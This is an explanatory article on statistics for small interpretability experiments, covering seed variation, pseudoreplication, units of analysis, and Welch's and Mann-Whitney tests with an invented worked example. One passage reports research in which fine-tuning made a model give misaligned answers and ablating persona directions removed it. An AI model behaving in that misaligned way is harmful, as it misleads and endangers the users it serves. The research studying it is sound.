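# Statistical tests for small experiments on the internals of neural networks

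## What is being compared in a small experiment on model internals?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Researchers try to work out what the numbers the network computes along the way represent, and they change some of them to see whether the output changes. Many of their experiments are comparisons. For example, a team fine-tunes (further trains) a few copies of a language model on one data set and a few more on another, then checks whether the two groups differ internally. The groups are usually small, and models trained in the same way also differ from one another, sometimes by enough to be mistaken for an effect of the data. Using a statistical test for small samples here requires some care about exactly what is being compared.

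### Activations, directions and interventions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Every layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. At any layer, it equals the vector for the input plus everything the layers so far have added. The numbers that a network computes for a particular input, in the residual stream or elsewhere, are its activations. Training sets the network's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next.

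A single entry in an activation vector seldom has a clear meaning, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction φ is a vector with as many entries as the activation vector h. The projection of h on φ, written φᵀh, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. With activations (3, 1) and direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the direction corresponds to a concept, the projection measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. However, Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

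Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. For refusal, they average the activations over prompts that a model refuses, then subtract the average over matched prompts that it answers.

A projection measures only what is present in the activations, so researchers intervene to learn whether the network uses it. In an ablation, they replace a component's activations with zeros or with their average and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, the replacements are usually the same network's activations on a deliberately altered input. If M is a score of the output, the effect is M for the untouched network minus M after the replacement. Steering adds a multiple of a direction φ to the residual stream h, which becomes h + cφ, where c sets the strength.

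*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used both steps. For each belief it trained, it took the mean difference in activations between the trained and untrained models over twelve test items, then added that direction to the untrained model at one, two and four times its size. The largest shifts on its belief inventory were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points in the three models it tried. Ablation can also run throughout training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applied this to a fine-tune that otherwise made 27.7% of the model's judged answers misaligned. Removing a small set of directions from the residual stream reduced that rate to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%.

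Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that experiments like these usually end in a point estimate, a single number with no margin of error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that when such numbers are unstable, they can give people unjustified confidence in a model's safety. One source of instability is the random seed.

### Seeds, and why there are so few runs

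A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Training twice with the same seed produces nearly the same model, while changing the seed produces a different one. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) identifies two ways the seed affects the model: it determines the order of the training batches and the initial values of the parameters. In fine-tuning, the seed determines fewer of the initial values because most come from the existing model. Often the only random ones are in an adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to weights that training otherwise leaves unchanged.

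How much the seed matters depends on what one measures. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared adapters trained from fifteen seeds to predict brain responses. Their changes to the weights were almost at right angles to each other (a cosine of 0.026, where 1 would mean the same direction). This came from the random starting matrix, which training barely changed, so it is not evidence that the seeds led to different solutions. The changes to the predictions, read out in a common way, correlated at 0.934 across seeds. The paper recommends comparing adapters on activations rather than weights.

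Evidence on whether internal mechanisms in general vary across seeds is mixed. Barez and colleagues report that representations, and when they form during training, are largely consistent across seeds. They also caution that an explanation of one trained model does not establish that other models of the same kind work the same way. An experimenter has to find out how much the seed affects the outcome being studied, which requires several runs. A run is one independently trained or fine-tuned model.

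Some experiments vary the seed without retraining the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used seeds to choose which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) to ablate as a random control. For Pythia 1B, an open language model, the first reported seed gave 36.05%, while eight further seeds averaged about 8%. For OLMo 1B, another open model, the first value was at the median, and the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.40 percentage points. The paper was right to check further seeds, but because no model was retrained, these figures measure only variation in the control and cannot be used to estimate variation between training runs.

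Runs are scarce because each one requires training another model. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) trained 32 models, eight seeds in each of four conditions, at an average of 9.8 hours each, which is about thirteen days if they run one after another. Itzhak and colleagues say comparisons across several seeds are rare for this reason, and used three themselves. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) uses five per condition. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which trained small language models with different combinations of five design choices, checked the three largest interactions with one more seed. Public collections of models help a little. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used nine released seeds of Pythia-14M to test whether its findings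 about attention heads held beyond a single model, though that model, with 14 million parameters, is tiny by present standards.

Items are the prompts, images or examples on which a researcher measures a run. They are much easier to add than runs, so papers tend to have very many items and very few runs. For example, the 27.7% in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* comes from 2,100 judged answers and three seeds. The larger number may not be the right sample size, because the prompts may not be independent observations.

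### An invented experiment

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain kind of training data strengthens a model's representation of some concept. She fine-tunes twenty-four models. Half of them get the target data and half get control data. Half start from checkpoint A and half from checkpoint B, two saved stages of the same pretrained model. Crossing the two factors gives four cells, with six runs in each. Every run has a seed of its own, so no run in one cell is the partner of a run in another. (*Learned, Then Lost* reused the same eight seeds in all four conditions. Its runs form matched sets, and a test can take advantage of that.)

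She chose the layer, the prompts and the direction φ before fine-tuning any of the models. If she had found the direction by subtracting the control runs' activations from the target runs', the projection would tend to separate the two groups even if the data made no difference. For each run, she averages φᵀh over all the prompts to get one number. All the numbers below are made up.

| Training data | Starting checkpoint | Mean projection of each run | Mean | Variance |
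|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A | 2.1, 2.6, 1.8, 3.0, 2.4, 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.256 |
| Control | A | 1.4, 1.7, 1.5, 1.6, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.020 |
| Target | B | 1.6, 1.1, 1.9, 1.3, 1.5, 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.112 |
| Control | B | 1.2, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 1.4, 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.020 |

A cell's variance is the sum of its runs' squared distances from their mean, divided by one less than the number of runs. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The target runs are much more spread out than the control runs, and at A their variance is almost thirteen times as large. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* reports a similar difference in real data. Over five seeds, the outcome score had a standard deviation of 0.07 in the condition with the largest effect and 0.03 in the control condition.

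In a real experiment with this kind of design, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction data sets, with three seeds per combination. They measured the models' behaviour, using scores on 32 cognitive biases, and found that pretraining shaped a model's pattern of biases more than the fine-tuning data did.

### What a test would say about these numbers

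The six models in a cell are a sample from the population of all models that the same recipe would produce with other seeds. The estimand is the quantity in that population that the researcher wants to know. At checkpoint A, it is the difference between the population means under target and control data, which she estimates as 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0.

The standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if she repeated the whole experiment with new seeds. For a mean, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n, the number of independent observations. If each run counts as one observation, the standard error is 0.51/√6 = 0.21 for the target runs at A and 0.14/√6 = 0.06 for the control runs. Because of the square root, halving a standard error takes four times as many runs.

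A standardised effect size divides the difference by a standard deviation, so that outcomes on different scales can be compared. When the two groups have unequal spreads, one has to say which standard deviation was used. The difference of 1.0 at A is 7.1 standard deviations of the control runs, 2.0 standard deviations of the target runs, and 2.7 if the standard deviation is the square root of the two groups' average variance.

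A test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that the difference in the population is zero. It reduces the data to a test statistic, which measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model are true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the p-value depends on the whole model. A small p-value may therefore mean that the null hypothesis is false, or that some other assumption is, including the assumption that nobody picked this result for presentation because its p-value was small.

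The researcher reports a difference as "significant" if p is at or below a threshold α, commonly 0.05, which she must fix before seeing the data. The false-positive rate is how often a test reports a difference when its null hypothesis is true. It should equal α, the nominal level, but with small groups it does not always do so. Power is how often the test reports a difference when an effect of a stated size is real. Low power is the persistent problem with small experiments. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, notes that even large effects may give unimpressive p-values when the sample is small.

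A 95% confidence interval contains the effect sizes that a test at α = 0.05 would not reject. Over many uses, 95% of the intervals built by the same procedure should contain the true value. This rate, called coverage, describes the procedure and does not mean that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Readers misinterpret this too, but the mistake does less harm. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that people who see results as intervals are less likely to state flatly that an effect does or does not exist.

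### Three claims from one table

A paper could make three claims from the table. The first is that the target data raise the projection at checkpoint A, where the mean is 2.5 for the target runs and 1.5 for the control runs, and the lowest target run (1.8) is above the highest control run (1.7). The second is that the target data have no effect at checkpoint B, where the means are 1.4 and 1.3 and the runs overlap almost entirely. The third is that the effect of the data depends on the checkpoint, since the difference in means is 1.0 at A and 0.1 at B.

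Authors often write these claims in a single sentence, but one analysis can't support all of them. The claim about B is that there is no effect, and a non-significant result is not evidence of that. The claim about dependence, which statisticians call an interaction, is about the gap of 0.9 between the two differences, which has its own uncertainty.

The 0.9 also raises a non-statistical difficulty. Barez and colleagues note that the directions for a concept can drift during training, so a direction found at one checkpoint does not automatically have a counterpart at another. If φ fits the concept less well at B, the projection there could stay flat even if the target data strengthened the concept as much as at A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this kind of failure, a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it, from estimation error,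 which includes variation across seeds. More runs would reduce the estimation error but not the mismatch. The researcher would have to check the direction itself, for instance by steering along φ in models that start from B and seeing whether their behaviour changes as it does at A.

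## What counts as one independent observation?

Every number in the researcher's table is an average over prompts. If she used 100 prompts, each cell has 600 projections behind its six run means. Testing all 600 as independent observations would overstate the evidence, because adding prompts doesn't add trained models. At checkpoint B, the means are 1.4 and 1.3. Suppose the projections within a run have a variance of 1.0 across prompts. Treating them all as independent gives the difference of 0.1 a standard error of 0.059, so it is 1.7 standard errors from zero. With 1,000 prompts and the same run means, it would be 5.3 standard errors from zero, and any test would report a significant effect of the training data. Calculated from the six run means in each cell, the standard error is √(0.112/6 + 0.020/6) = 0.148, and the difference is 0.67 standard errors from zero, however many prompts went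 into those means.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. It means counting observations as independent when they share a source of variation that the claim has to account for. All 100 prompts in a run share a seed, so if that seed produces a model with a strong projection, the projection will tend to be strong on every prompt. The same problem arises with the tokens in a prompt, the attention heads in a model and repeated samples of its output. Measuring more of them describes that one model more precisely, but gives little information about what a model trained from a different seed would look like.

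### The claim determines the unit

The unit of analysis is what a test counts as one independent observation. It depends on what the researcher wants to claim, so the same 24 models can give several values of n.

| Claim | Unit | n in the example |
|---|---|---|
| This fine-tuned model has a mean projection of 2.1 on these 100 prompts | None, because nothing is sampled | – |
| This fine-tuned model has a mean projection of about 2.1 on prompts of this kind | Prompt | 100 |
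| Fine-tuning checkpoint A on the target data gives a higher projection than the control data | Run | 6 per cell |
| The same holds for checkpoints in general | Checkpoint | 2 |

Pooling the runs gives twelve per data set, but a claim about checkpoints in general would still be based on only two checkpoints. The researcher also picked both herself, from the same pretrained model. She should treat A and B as fixed cases and report what happened at each. Her data sets are fixed cases too, and a claim about "this kind of training data" would need several data sets of that kind.

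Claims about a single model are legitimate, and a lot of interpretability research makes no others, but they still need the right unit of observation. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each either B or C. They measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed with the number of Bs, then looked for the attention heads responsible. Their unit is a unique pair of prompts, one with many Bs and one with few. When the symbols come in random order, there are many such pairs. When all the Bs come first, or all the Cs, or the two alternate, the count determines the whole prompt, so there is only one pair, and running it 96 times adds no independent observations.

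Li and colleagues therefore give no interval for those three conditions. In one comparison of two ways to select heads, they report a difference of 0.039 for the random order, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.065. For the other orders, they give only the estimates of 0.006, 0.030 and 0.031. They add that a missing interval does not mean zero uncertainty.

Some of their interventions replace a head's output with a randomly drawn one. They repeat each of these twelve times and average the model's responses for each prompt before calculating the score. They report the spread over the twelve draws separately, because it measures the noise in the intervention and gives no information about other prompts.

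Results can vary a lot across inputs even when the model stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* studied circuits, the sets of internal connections that a method picks out as responsible for a behaviour. It used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three language tasks. For each combination, it built 100 data sets by sampling the original inputs with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. The scores used to choose the connections were also noisy. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs was about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

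The overlap was higher, at 79%, with new data sets from the same source. Part of the instability may therefore come from the resampling, which on average leaves out over a third of the distinct inputs. None of this variation comes from training, so the 100 resamples can't show whether a second GPT-2 small trained with another seed would have a quite different circuit.

An interval calculated by resampling inputs doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained small language models in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. They compared five ways of routing, with three seeds each, and calculated intervals by resampling 50 batches of validation text. When they applied this procedure to two models that differed only in seed, the difference in loss was −0.013, with a 95% interval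 from −0.021 to −0.005. This interval excludes zero, so it would usually be read as a significant difference between configurations.

One of those two models probably does predict such text slightly better, but the result is about the two models and not their configuration. For a second configuration, the difference between the same two seeds was −0.003 and not significant. Six of the ten comparisons between different ways of routing also had intervals that excluded zero, and one of those differences (0.012) was smaller than the one between two seeds of the same configuration. Ternovtsii and Bilak list the score of every run, so a reader can redo the comparison with runs as the unit.

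### Seed variance and item variance

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, express the problem as a two-level model. A run has a true score, μ + a, where μ is the average for its training method and a is the effect of its seed. Across seeds, a has variance σ². Nobody observes the true score, only an estimate from a limited number of items, and the error of that estimate has variance v. If each run gets its own independent sample of items, then

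variance of a run's score = σ² + v.

The mean of n runs has variance (σ² + v)/n, where σ² is the variance between runs and v is the variance from testing each run on a limited number of items. The variance of the difference between two methods is the sum of two such terms. Adding runs reduces the contribution of both σ² and v, while adding items reduces only v.

In the invented experiment, v would be 1.0/100 = 0.01 if every run had its own prompts. The target runs at A have a total variance of 0.256, which leaves about 0.246 for the seed. Using 400 prompts per run instead of 100 would reduce the total to 0.2485 and the standard error of the mean from 0.207 to 0.204. Using twelve runs instead of six, with the original 100 prompts, would reduce the standard error to about 0.146. The control runs at A have a total variance of only 0.020, so the prompts would account for half of it, and a larger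 prompt set would reduce it noticeably. But those runs contribute little to the uncertainty of the difference.

The ordinary variance of the run scores, s², is an unbiased estimate of the sum σ² + v, so she does not have to separate the two parts. If she reduces each run to one number and tests those numbers, the test already accounts for the noise from the prompts.

Knopov and Shvai applied the model to two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The score measured how well the image model could tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With thousands of test images, the item variance was 14% of s², so even unlimited images would have reduced the standard error by only about 7%. The 14% is a rough estimate because it is based on four runs.

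They also examined 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, pretrained from different seeds and fine-tuned with the same recipe. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.2 percentage points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. Researchers can't assume that seed noise will be similar from one outcome to the next.

### When every run gets the same prompts

The two-level formula assumes that each run is scored on different items, but researchers nearly always score all runs on the same test set, as in the invented experiment. A prompt that produces a strong projection in one run then tends to do so in every run. This raises all the runs' scores together, so it cancels out of the differences between them.

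Knopov and Shvai show that the run scores alone are still enough. Once the test set is fixed, the runs of one method are independent draws from the same distribution, and s² estimates its variance. Adding a separate term for the items would overstate that variance. On one of the BERT tasks, 82% of the items were classified correctly by all 25 runs, so the runs' accuracies differed far less than expected from the usual formula for item sampling. The item variance from that formula was 3.6 times s², so adding it to s² would make the estimate 4.6 times too large.

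In return, the conclusion concerns that particular test set. If Δ is the difference between the methods over all possible items, the difference on test set T is

Δ(T) = Δ + d₁(T) − d₂(T),

where d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which this test set happens to favour each method. Suppose the target data strengthen the concept mainly in prompts about people, and two thirds of the researcher's prompts happen to be about people. She would find a larger effect than she would with a more varied set. All her runs would show it, s² would give no warning, and further runs would only make her more certain of the same figure.

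How a researcher can account for her choice of prompts depends on where they came from. If they are a random sample from a larger collection, she can resample them to estimate the uncertainty they add, or she can draw a new sample for every run. If she wrote them all herself, resampling won't show how her choice affected the result, so she needs a second set from another source.

### Measuring the noise between runs

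Researchers often compare one base model with one fine-tuned descendant, but that comparison can't show how much the result varies between runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation by repeating the fine-tuning. They represented the language model Qwen3-1.7B as a graph of internal features that tend to be active together, keeping the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two graphs is one minus the share of their combined links that occur in both. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), here on examples of function calls, moved the graph 0.057 to 0.061 away from the base model. Four runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. So two runs of the same recipe can differ from each other by more than half as much as either differs from the base.

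Four runs form six pairs, but the pairs share runs, so they are not six independent observations. Chen and colleagues prove that counting pairs does not strengthen the test. Their null hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes the graph no more than a change of seed does. Under that hypothesis, the base and the k fine-tuned runs are k + 1 interchangeable models, and the probability that the base is the odd one out can be as high as 1/(k + 1). With four runs, the strongest result this argument can guarantee is p ≤ 0.2, however large the gap between the base and the runs. They therefore treat their most striking number, a displacement 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between runs, as a description and not as a test result.

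A stronger test compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using four runs of each trained for the same number of steps. All four SFT runs moved further from the base model than any of the DPO runs. In this comparison, the eight runs do count as eight observations. If the method made no difference, the probability that two groups of four would separate completely, in either direction, would be at most 2 × 4! × 4!/8! = 1/35, or about 0.029.

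Chen and colleagues compare each recipe only with reruns of that recipe, measured in the same way. Using noise from another procedure would have changed their results for DPO. Three of the four DPO models at 12 training steps, one at 29 and three at 60 lay further from the base than any two DPO runs lay from each other. The SFT runs were more spread out, and none of the DPO models would have exceeded the spread between them.

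Rebuilding a graph on a different type of GPU also changed it, by about as much as changing the seed did. In an earlier analysis, the base graph came from a different type of GPU than most of the others, and the number of DPO models that differed from the base by more than the noise seemed to rise with training, from none to two to four. The trend disappeared when all the graphs came from one type of GPU, and the claim was withdrawn. More seeds would not have exposed this error, because every comparison used the same base graph.

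### Pairs

In a paired design, the same unit appears under both conditions. For instance, the researcher could ablate the direction φ in each of the six target runs at A and compare the model's output before and after. The two values from one run are not independent, so she should subtract one from the other and test whether the six differences average zero. Her n is six, not twelve. If the two conditions have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and their values correlate at ρ, a difference has variance

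σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

The more the two values have in common, the more noise the subtraction removes.

Results can also be paired by prompt. Ternovtsii and Bilak subtracted the losses of two models batch by batch, so that a difficult batch did not count against either model. This makes the comparison between those two models more precise, but it doesn't show whether the difference would hold for other models.

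Runs that share a seed number aren't necessarily paired. In the image experiment that Knopov and Shvai reanalysed, both training methods used seeds 42 and 123. Scores for individual images correlated at 0.878 between runs with the same seed and at 0.876 between runs with different seeds, so sharing a seed made practically no difference. The BERT runs were paired, because Knopov and Shvai fine-tuned each pretrained model at both of the learning rates they were comparing. They then tested the differences between the two rates within each model.

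Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the variance). Six pairs give five, while two separate groups of six give up to ten. A 95% interval therefore extends 2.57 standard errors to each side with pairing, compared with as little as 2.23 without it. If the correlation within pairs is weak, the paired analysis can be less precise.

The pairs have to come from the design, and the invented experiment has no pairs because the order of the runs within a cell is arbitrary. The difference at A has a standard error of 0.21. If the researcher sorted both lists from lowest to highest and subtracted them row by row, the standard error would drop to 0.15, even though sorting adds no information.

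### Clusters and mixed models

Using one average per run is less convenient when runs have different numbers of usable prompts, or when several prompts share a template. Clustered standard errors keep all the individual observations. The calculation sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction increase the estimated variance instead of being treated as independent noise. Knopov and Shvai cite Miller (2024) for bringing this method to language-model evaluations, along with paired analyses and power calculations. Clustering by template is appropriate for a claim about one model on prompts of this kind, but a claim about training requires clustering by run.

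Clustered standard errors do not fix the problem of having few runs, because their justification assumes many clusters. If every run has the same number of prompts, the basic formula gives the standard error calculated from the run means, multiplied by √((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of runs. With five runs, this is 11% too small. For the target runs at A, it gives 0.19 instead of 0.21. Taking the cut-off from the normal distribution makes the interval even narrower.

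A mixed model describes each projection as the sum of an average for the condition, an effect of the run, an effect of the prompt and a remainder, and estimates the variance of each of the last three. With five runs per condition and a complete set of prompts, it estimates the difference between conditions about as precisely as a comparison of run means does. It is more useful when some measurements are missing. It can also estimate how much the effect of the training data varies from prompt to prompt, since 100 prompts provide plenty of information about that.

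Five runs provide very little information about the variance between runs. If the run effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for that variance extends from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. The estimate can also be exactly zero by chance, in which case the model treats prompts from the same run as if they did not share a seed. This reintroduces the pseudoreplication that the researcher was trying to avoid.

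Two checkpoints are too few to usefully estimate the variance between checkpoints, because they leave only one degree of freedom and the upper confidence limit is about a thousand times the estimate. She should enter the checkpoint as a fixed factor, with separate averages for A and B.

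## What do Welch's t-test and the Mann-Whitney test each ask?

With one number per run, the comparison at checkpoint A is between six target projections and six control projections. Researchers usually analyse such data with Welch's t-test or the Mann-Whitney test. The two tests give similar p-values at A, about 0.004 and 0.002 respectively, but they measure different quantities, so Mann-Whitney is not just a safer version of Welch's test for data that may not be normal. Welch's test compares the average projections under the two kinds of training data. The Mann-Whitney test pairs every target run with every control run and counts how often the target run has the higher projection. The target data can raise the average projection even if the target run has the lower projection in most pairs.

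### Welch's statistic and its degrees of freedom

Let the target and control populations have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². Because the runs are independent, the difference between the two sample means has variance

V = σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂.

If the researcher knew V, she could divide the difference by √V and compare the result with a normal distribution. She has to estimate it from the sample variances s₁² and s₂², which gives Welch's statistic:

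t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

At A, the estimate of V is 0.256/6 + 0.020/6 = 0.046. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.214, and the difference of 1.0 gives t = 4.66.

An estimated variance sometimes comes out too small by chance, which makes t too large. Large values of t are therefore more common than under a normal distribution, and the t-distribution allows for this with heavier tails. For a sample from a normal population, s² has n − 1 degrees of freedom and a variance of 2σ⁴/(n − 1), so fewer degrees of freedom mean a noisier estimate and heavier tails.

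The estimate of V adds two sample variances, which may differ in size and reliability, so no single number of degrees of freedom describes it exactly. The Welch-Satterthwaite method treats the sum as if it were one variance estimate with ν degrees of freedom, and chooses ν to make the noise match. One such estimate would have variance 2V²/ν. The actual sum has variance

2(σ₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + 2(σ₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1).

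Setting the two equal, solving for ν and inserting the sample variances gives

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)].

At A, ν is about 5.8. With six runs per group, ν must lie between 5 and 10, and it is near 5 here because the target runs contribute 93% of the estimated variance. The variance estimate is therefore hardly more reliable than one from the target runs alone. With 5.8 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.47 standard errors to each side, from 0.47 to 1.53, and p is about 0.004.

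Welch's t-test is approximate even when both populations are normal. The Behrens-Fisher problem is to compare the means of two normal populations whose variances are unknown and possibly unequal, and Knopov and Shvai note that it has no exact solution in the form of a standard t-test.

### Student's test and unequal groups

Student's t-test is the older version. It assumes that both populations have the same variance and pools the two samples to estimate it:

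s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2).

The standard error is then s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). When the groups are equal in size, this equals Welch's standard error, so t at A is again 4.66. But Student's test uses 10 degrees of freedom, which reduces p to about 0.0009 and narrows the interval to 0.52 to 1.48. The sample variances are too unequal to justify that extra precision.

Unequal groups cause more serious trouble, because the standard error itself goes wrong. Pooling gives more weight to the variance of the larger group, while in reality the smaller group's variance matters more, because that mean comes from fewer runs. In large samples, Student's squared standard error approaches σ₁²/n₂ + σ₂²/n₁, which is the correct formula with the group sizes swapped. Here is what happens with the two variances from A and twelve runs divided in different ways:

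| Target runs | Control runs | Welch's standard error | Student's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

With three target runs, a difference of 1.0 is 3.4 standard errors from zero by Welch's formula and 5.8 by Student's, which underestimates the standard error. A researcher could easily end up with this design by reusing control runs from an earlier experiment. With nine target runs, Student's formula overestimates the standard error, so the test would miss effects that the data support.

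Delacre, Lakens and Leys recommended Welch's test as the default in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (2017, corrected in 2022). According to a reply, *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"* (2025), Welch's test works as intended on normal data with unequal variances, but reports too many differences when the data are skewed and the groups are unequal. The reply also questions whether populations often have equal means and unequal variances, and suggests comparing whole distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov or Anderson-Darling test.

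A data set could quite plausibly make training outcomes vary more across seeds without changing their mean. At checkpoint B, the target runs have 5.6 times the variance of the control runs and nearly the same mean. A test that compares whole distributions could give a significant result because of the difference in spread alone, which would not support the claim that the target data strengthen the concept. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) advise against using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare seeds for much the same reason.

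### What Welch's test assumes

Welch's test assumes that the runs are independent and that the sample means are approximately normal. The normality assumption is still necessary even though Knopov and Shvai's variance formula holds for any distribution of seed effects.

The individual projections don't have to be normal if there are enough runs, because averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution. This helps little with six runs, which are also too few to show much about the shape of the population. Suppose one seed in twenty produced a model with an extremely strong projection. About three quarters of samples of six would contain no such model, and their mean and variance would both be too low, so the interval would be in the wrong place and too narrow. Much of the error would cancel out in the difference if both conditions had the same skew and the same number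 of runs, but not if only one condition were skewed.

### Counting pairs

Frank Wilcoxon published a rank-based test in 1945. Mann and Whitney introduced the equivalent statistic U two years later, which is why many authors call the test the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test (*How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*, Significance).

To calculate U, the researcher compares every target run with every control run. The target run scores 1 if its projection is higher, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if it is lower. U is the total. At A, the target run wins all 36 comparisons, so U = 36. At B, the target runs score as follows:

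| Target run at B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the six control runs | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |

This gives U = 21. Dividing U by the number of pairs estimates the probability of superiority, the chance that a random target run has a higher projection than a random control run, counting ties as half. The estimate is 1.00 at A and 21/36 = 0.58 at B. If she used the projection to guess which data a model was trained on, this fraction would also be the area under the ROC curve, a common score for classifiers.

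To calculate the p-value, suppose that the training data make no difference. Then all 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 ways to divide the twelve values into two groups of six are equally likely. Only one gives U = 36 and only one gives U = 0, so the exact two-sided p-value at A is 2/924 = 0.0022. At B, U is 21, which is 3 away from the middle value of 18. Of the 924 divisions, 632 give a U at least that far from 18, so p = 0.68.

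Nobody has to list the divisions one by one. *Optimal design of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-test* (2022) points to a recursive formula that Mann and Whitney gave in 1947 for data without ties. Take the highest value of all. If it belongs to one of the m target runs, it beats all n control runs and adds n to U. If it belongs to a control run, it adds nothing. Removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Writing N(u; m, n) for the number of divisions with U = u,

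N(u; m, n) = N(u − n; m − 1, n) + N(u; m, n − 1).

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the values. If every target projection at A were ten units higher, U would still be 36 and p would still be 0.0022, while Welch's t would rise from 4.66 to about 51. This can be useful when the scale is arbitrary. *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test* (Karch, 2021) gives an invented example with 10,000 patients per group and four levels of improvement. With the levels coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two means are equal and Welch's p is above 0.999. Changing the lowest code from 1 to 0 lowers Welch's p to 0.005, while the Mann-Whitney p stays above 0.999.

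The same issue comes up when a judge rates a model's answers on a scale with a few steps. However, if a researcher averages the ratings within each run before ranking the runs, the order of the averages can depend on the numbers used to code the steps, and applying the Mann-Whitney test afterward doesn't remove that dependence.

### What the null hypothesis is

The exact p-value assumes that all 924 divisions are equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and for independent runs it means that the two populations have identical distributions, with the same mean, spread and shape. The test mainly detects departures from this in which the probability of superiority differs from ½.

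*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?* (Fay and Proschan, 2010) describes how the same calculation can test different hypotheses under different assumptions, which change what the p-value means. For Mann-Whitney, the null hypothesis could be that the distributions are identical, that their medians are equal, or that the probability of superiority is ½. Karch shows that the test is valid for the last two only if the distributions are identical whenever that null hypothesis is true. So if the target data don't change the median or the probability of superiority, they must not change the spread either.

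*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) argues that the Mann-Whitney test's true null hypothesis is a probability of superiority of ½. In its simulation, two normal populations had the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Over 10,000 repetitions with 1,000 observations per group, the estimated probability of superiority averaged 0.500 even though the distributions were different, so the test can't be relied on to detect a difference in spread. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0155, about 20% larger than the 0.0129 given by the usual Mann-Whitney formula, which assumes identical distributions. The test's p-values are therefore too small for this null hypothesis.

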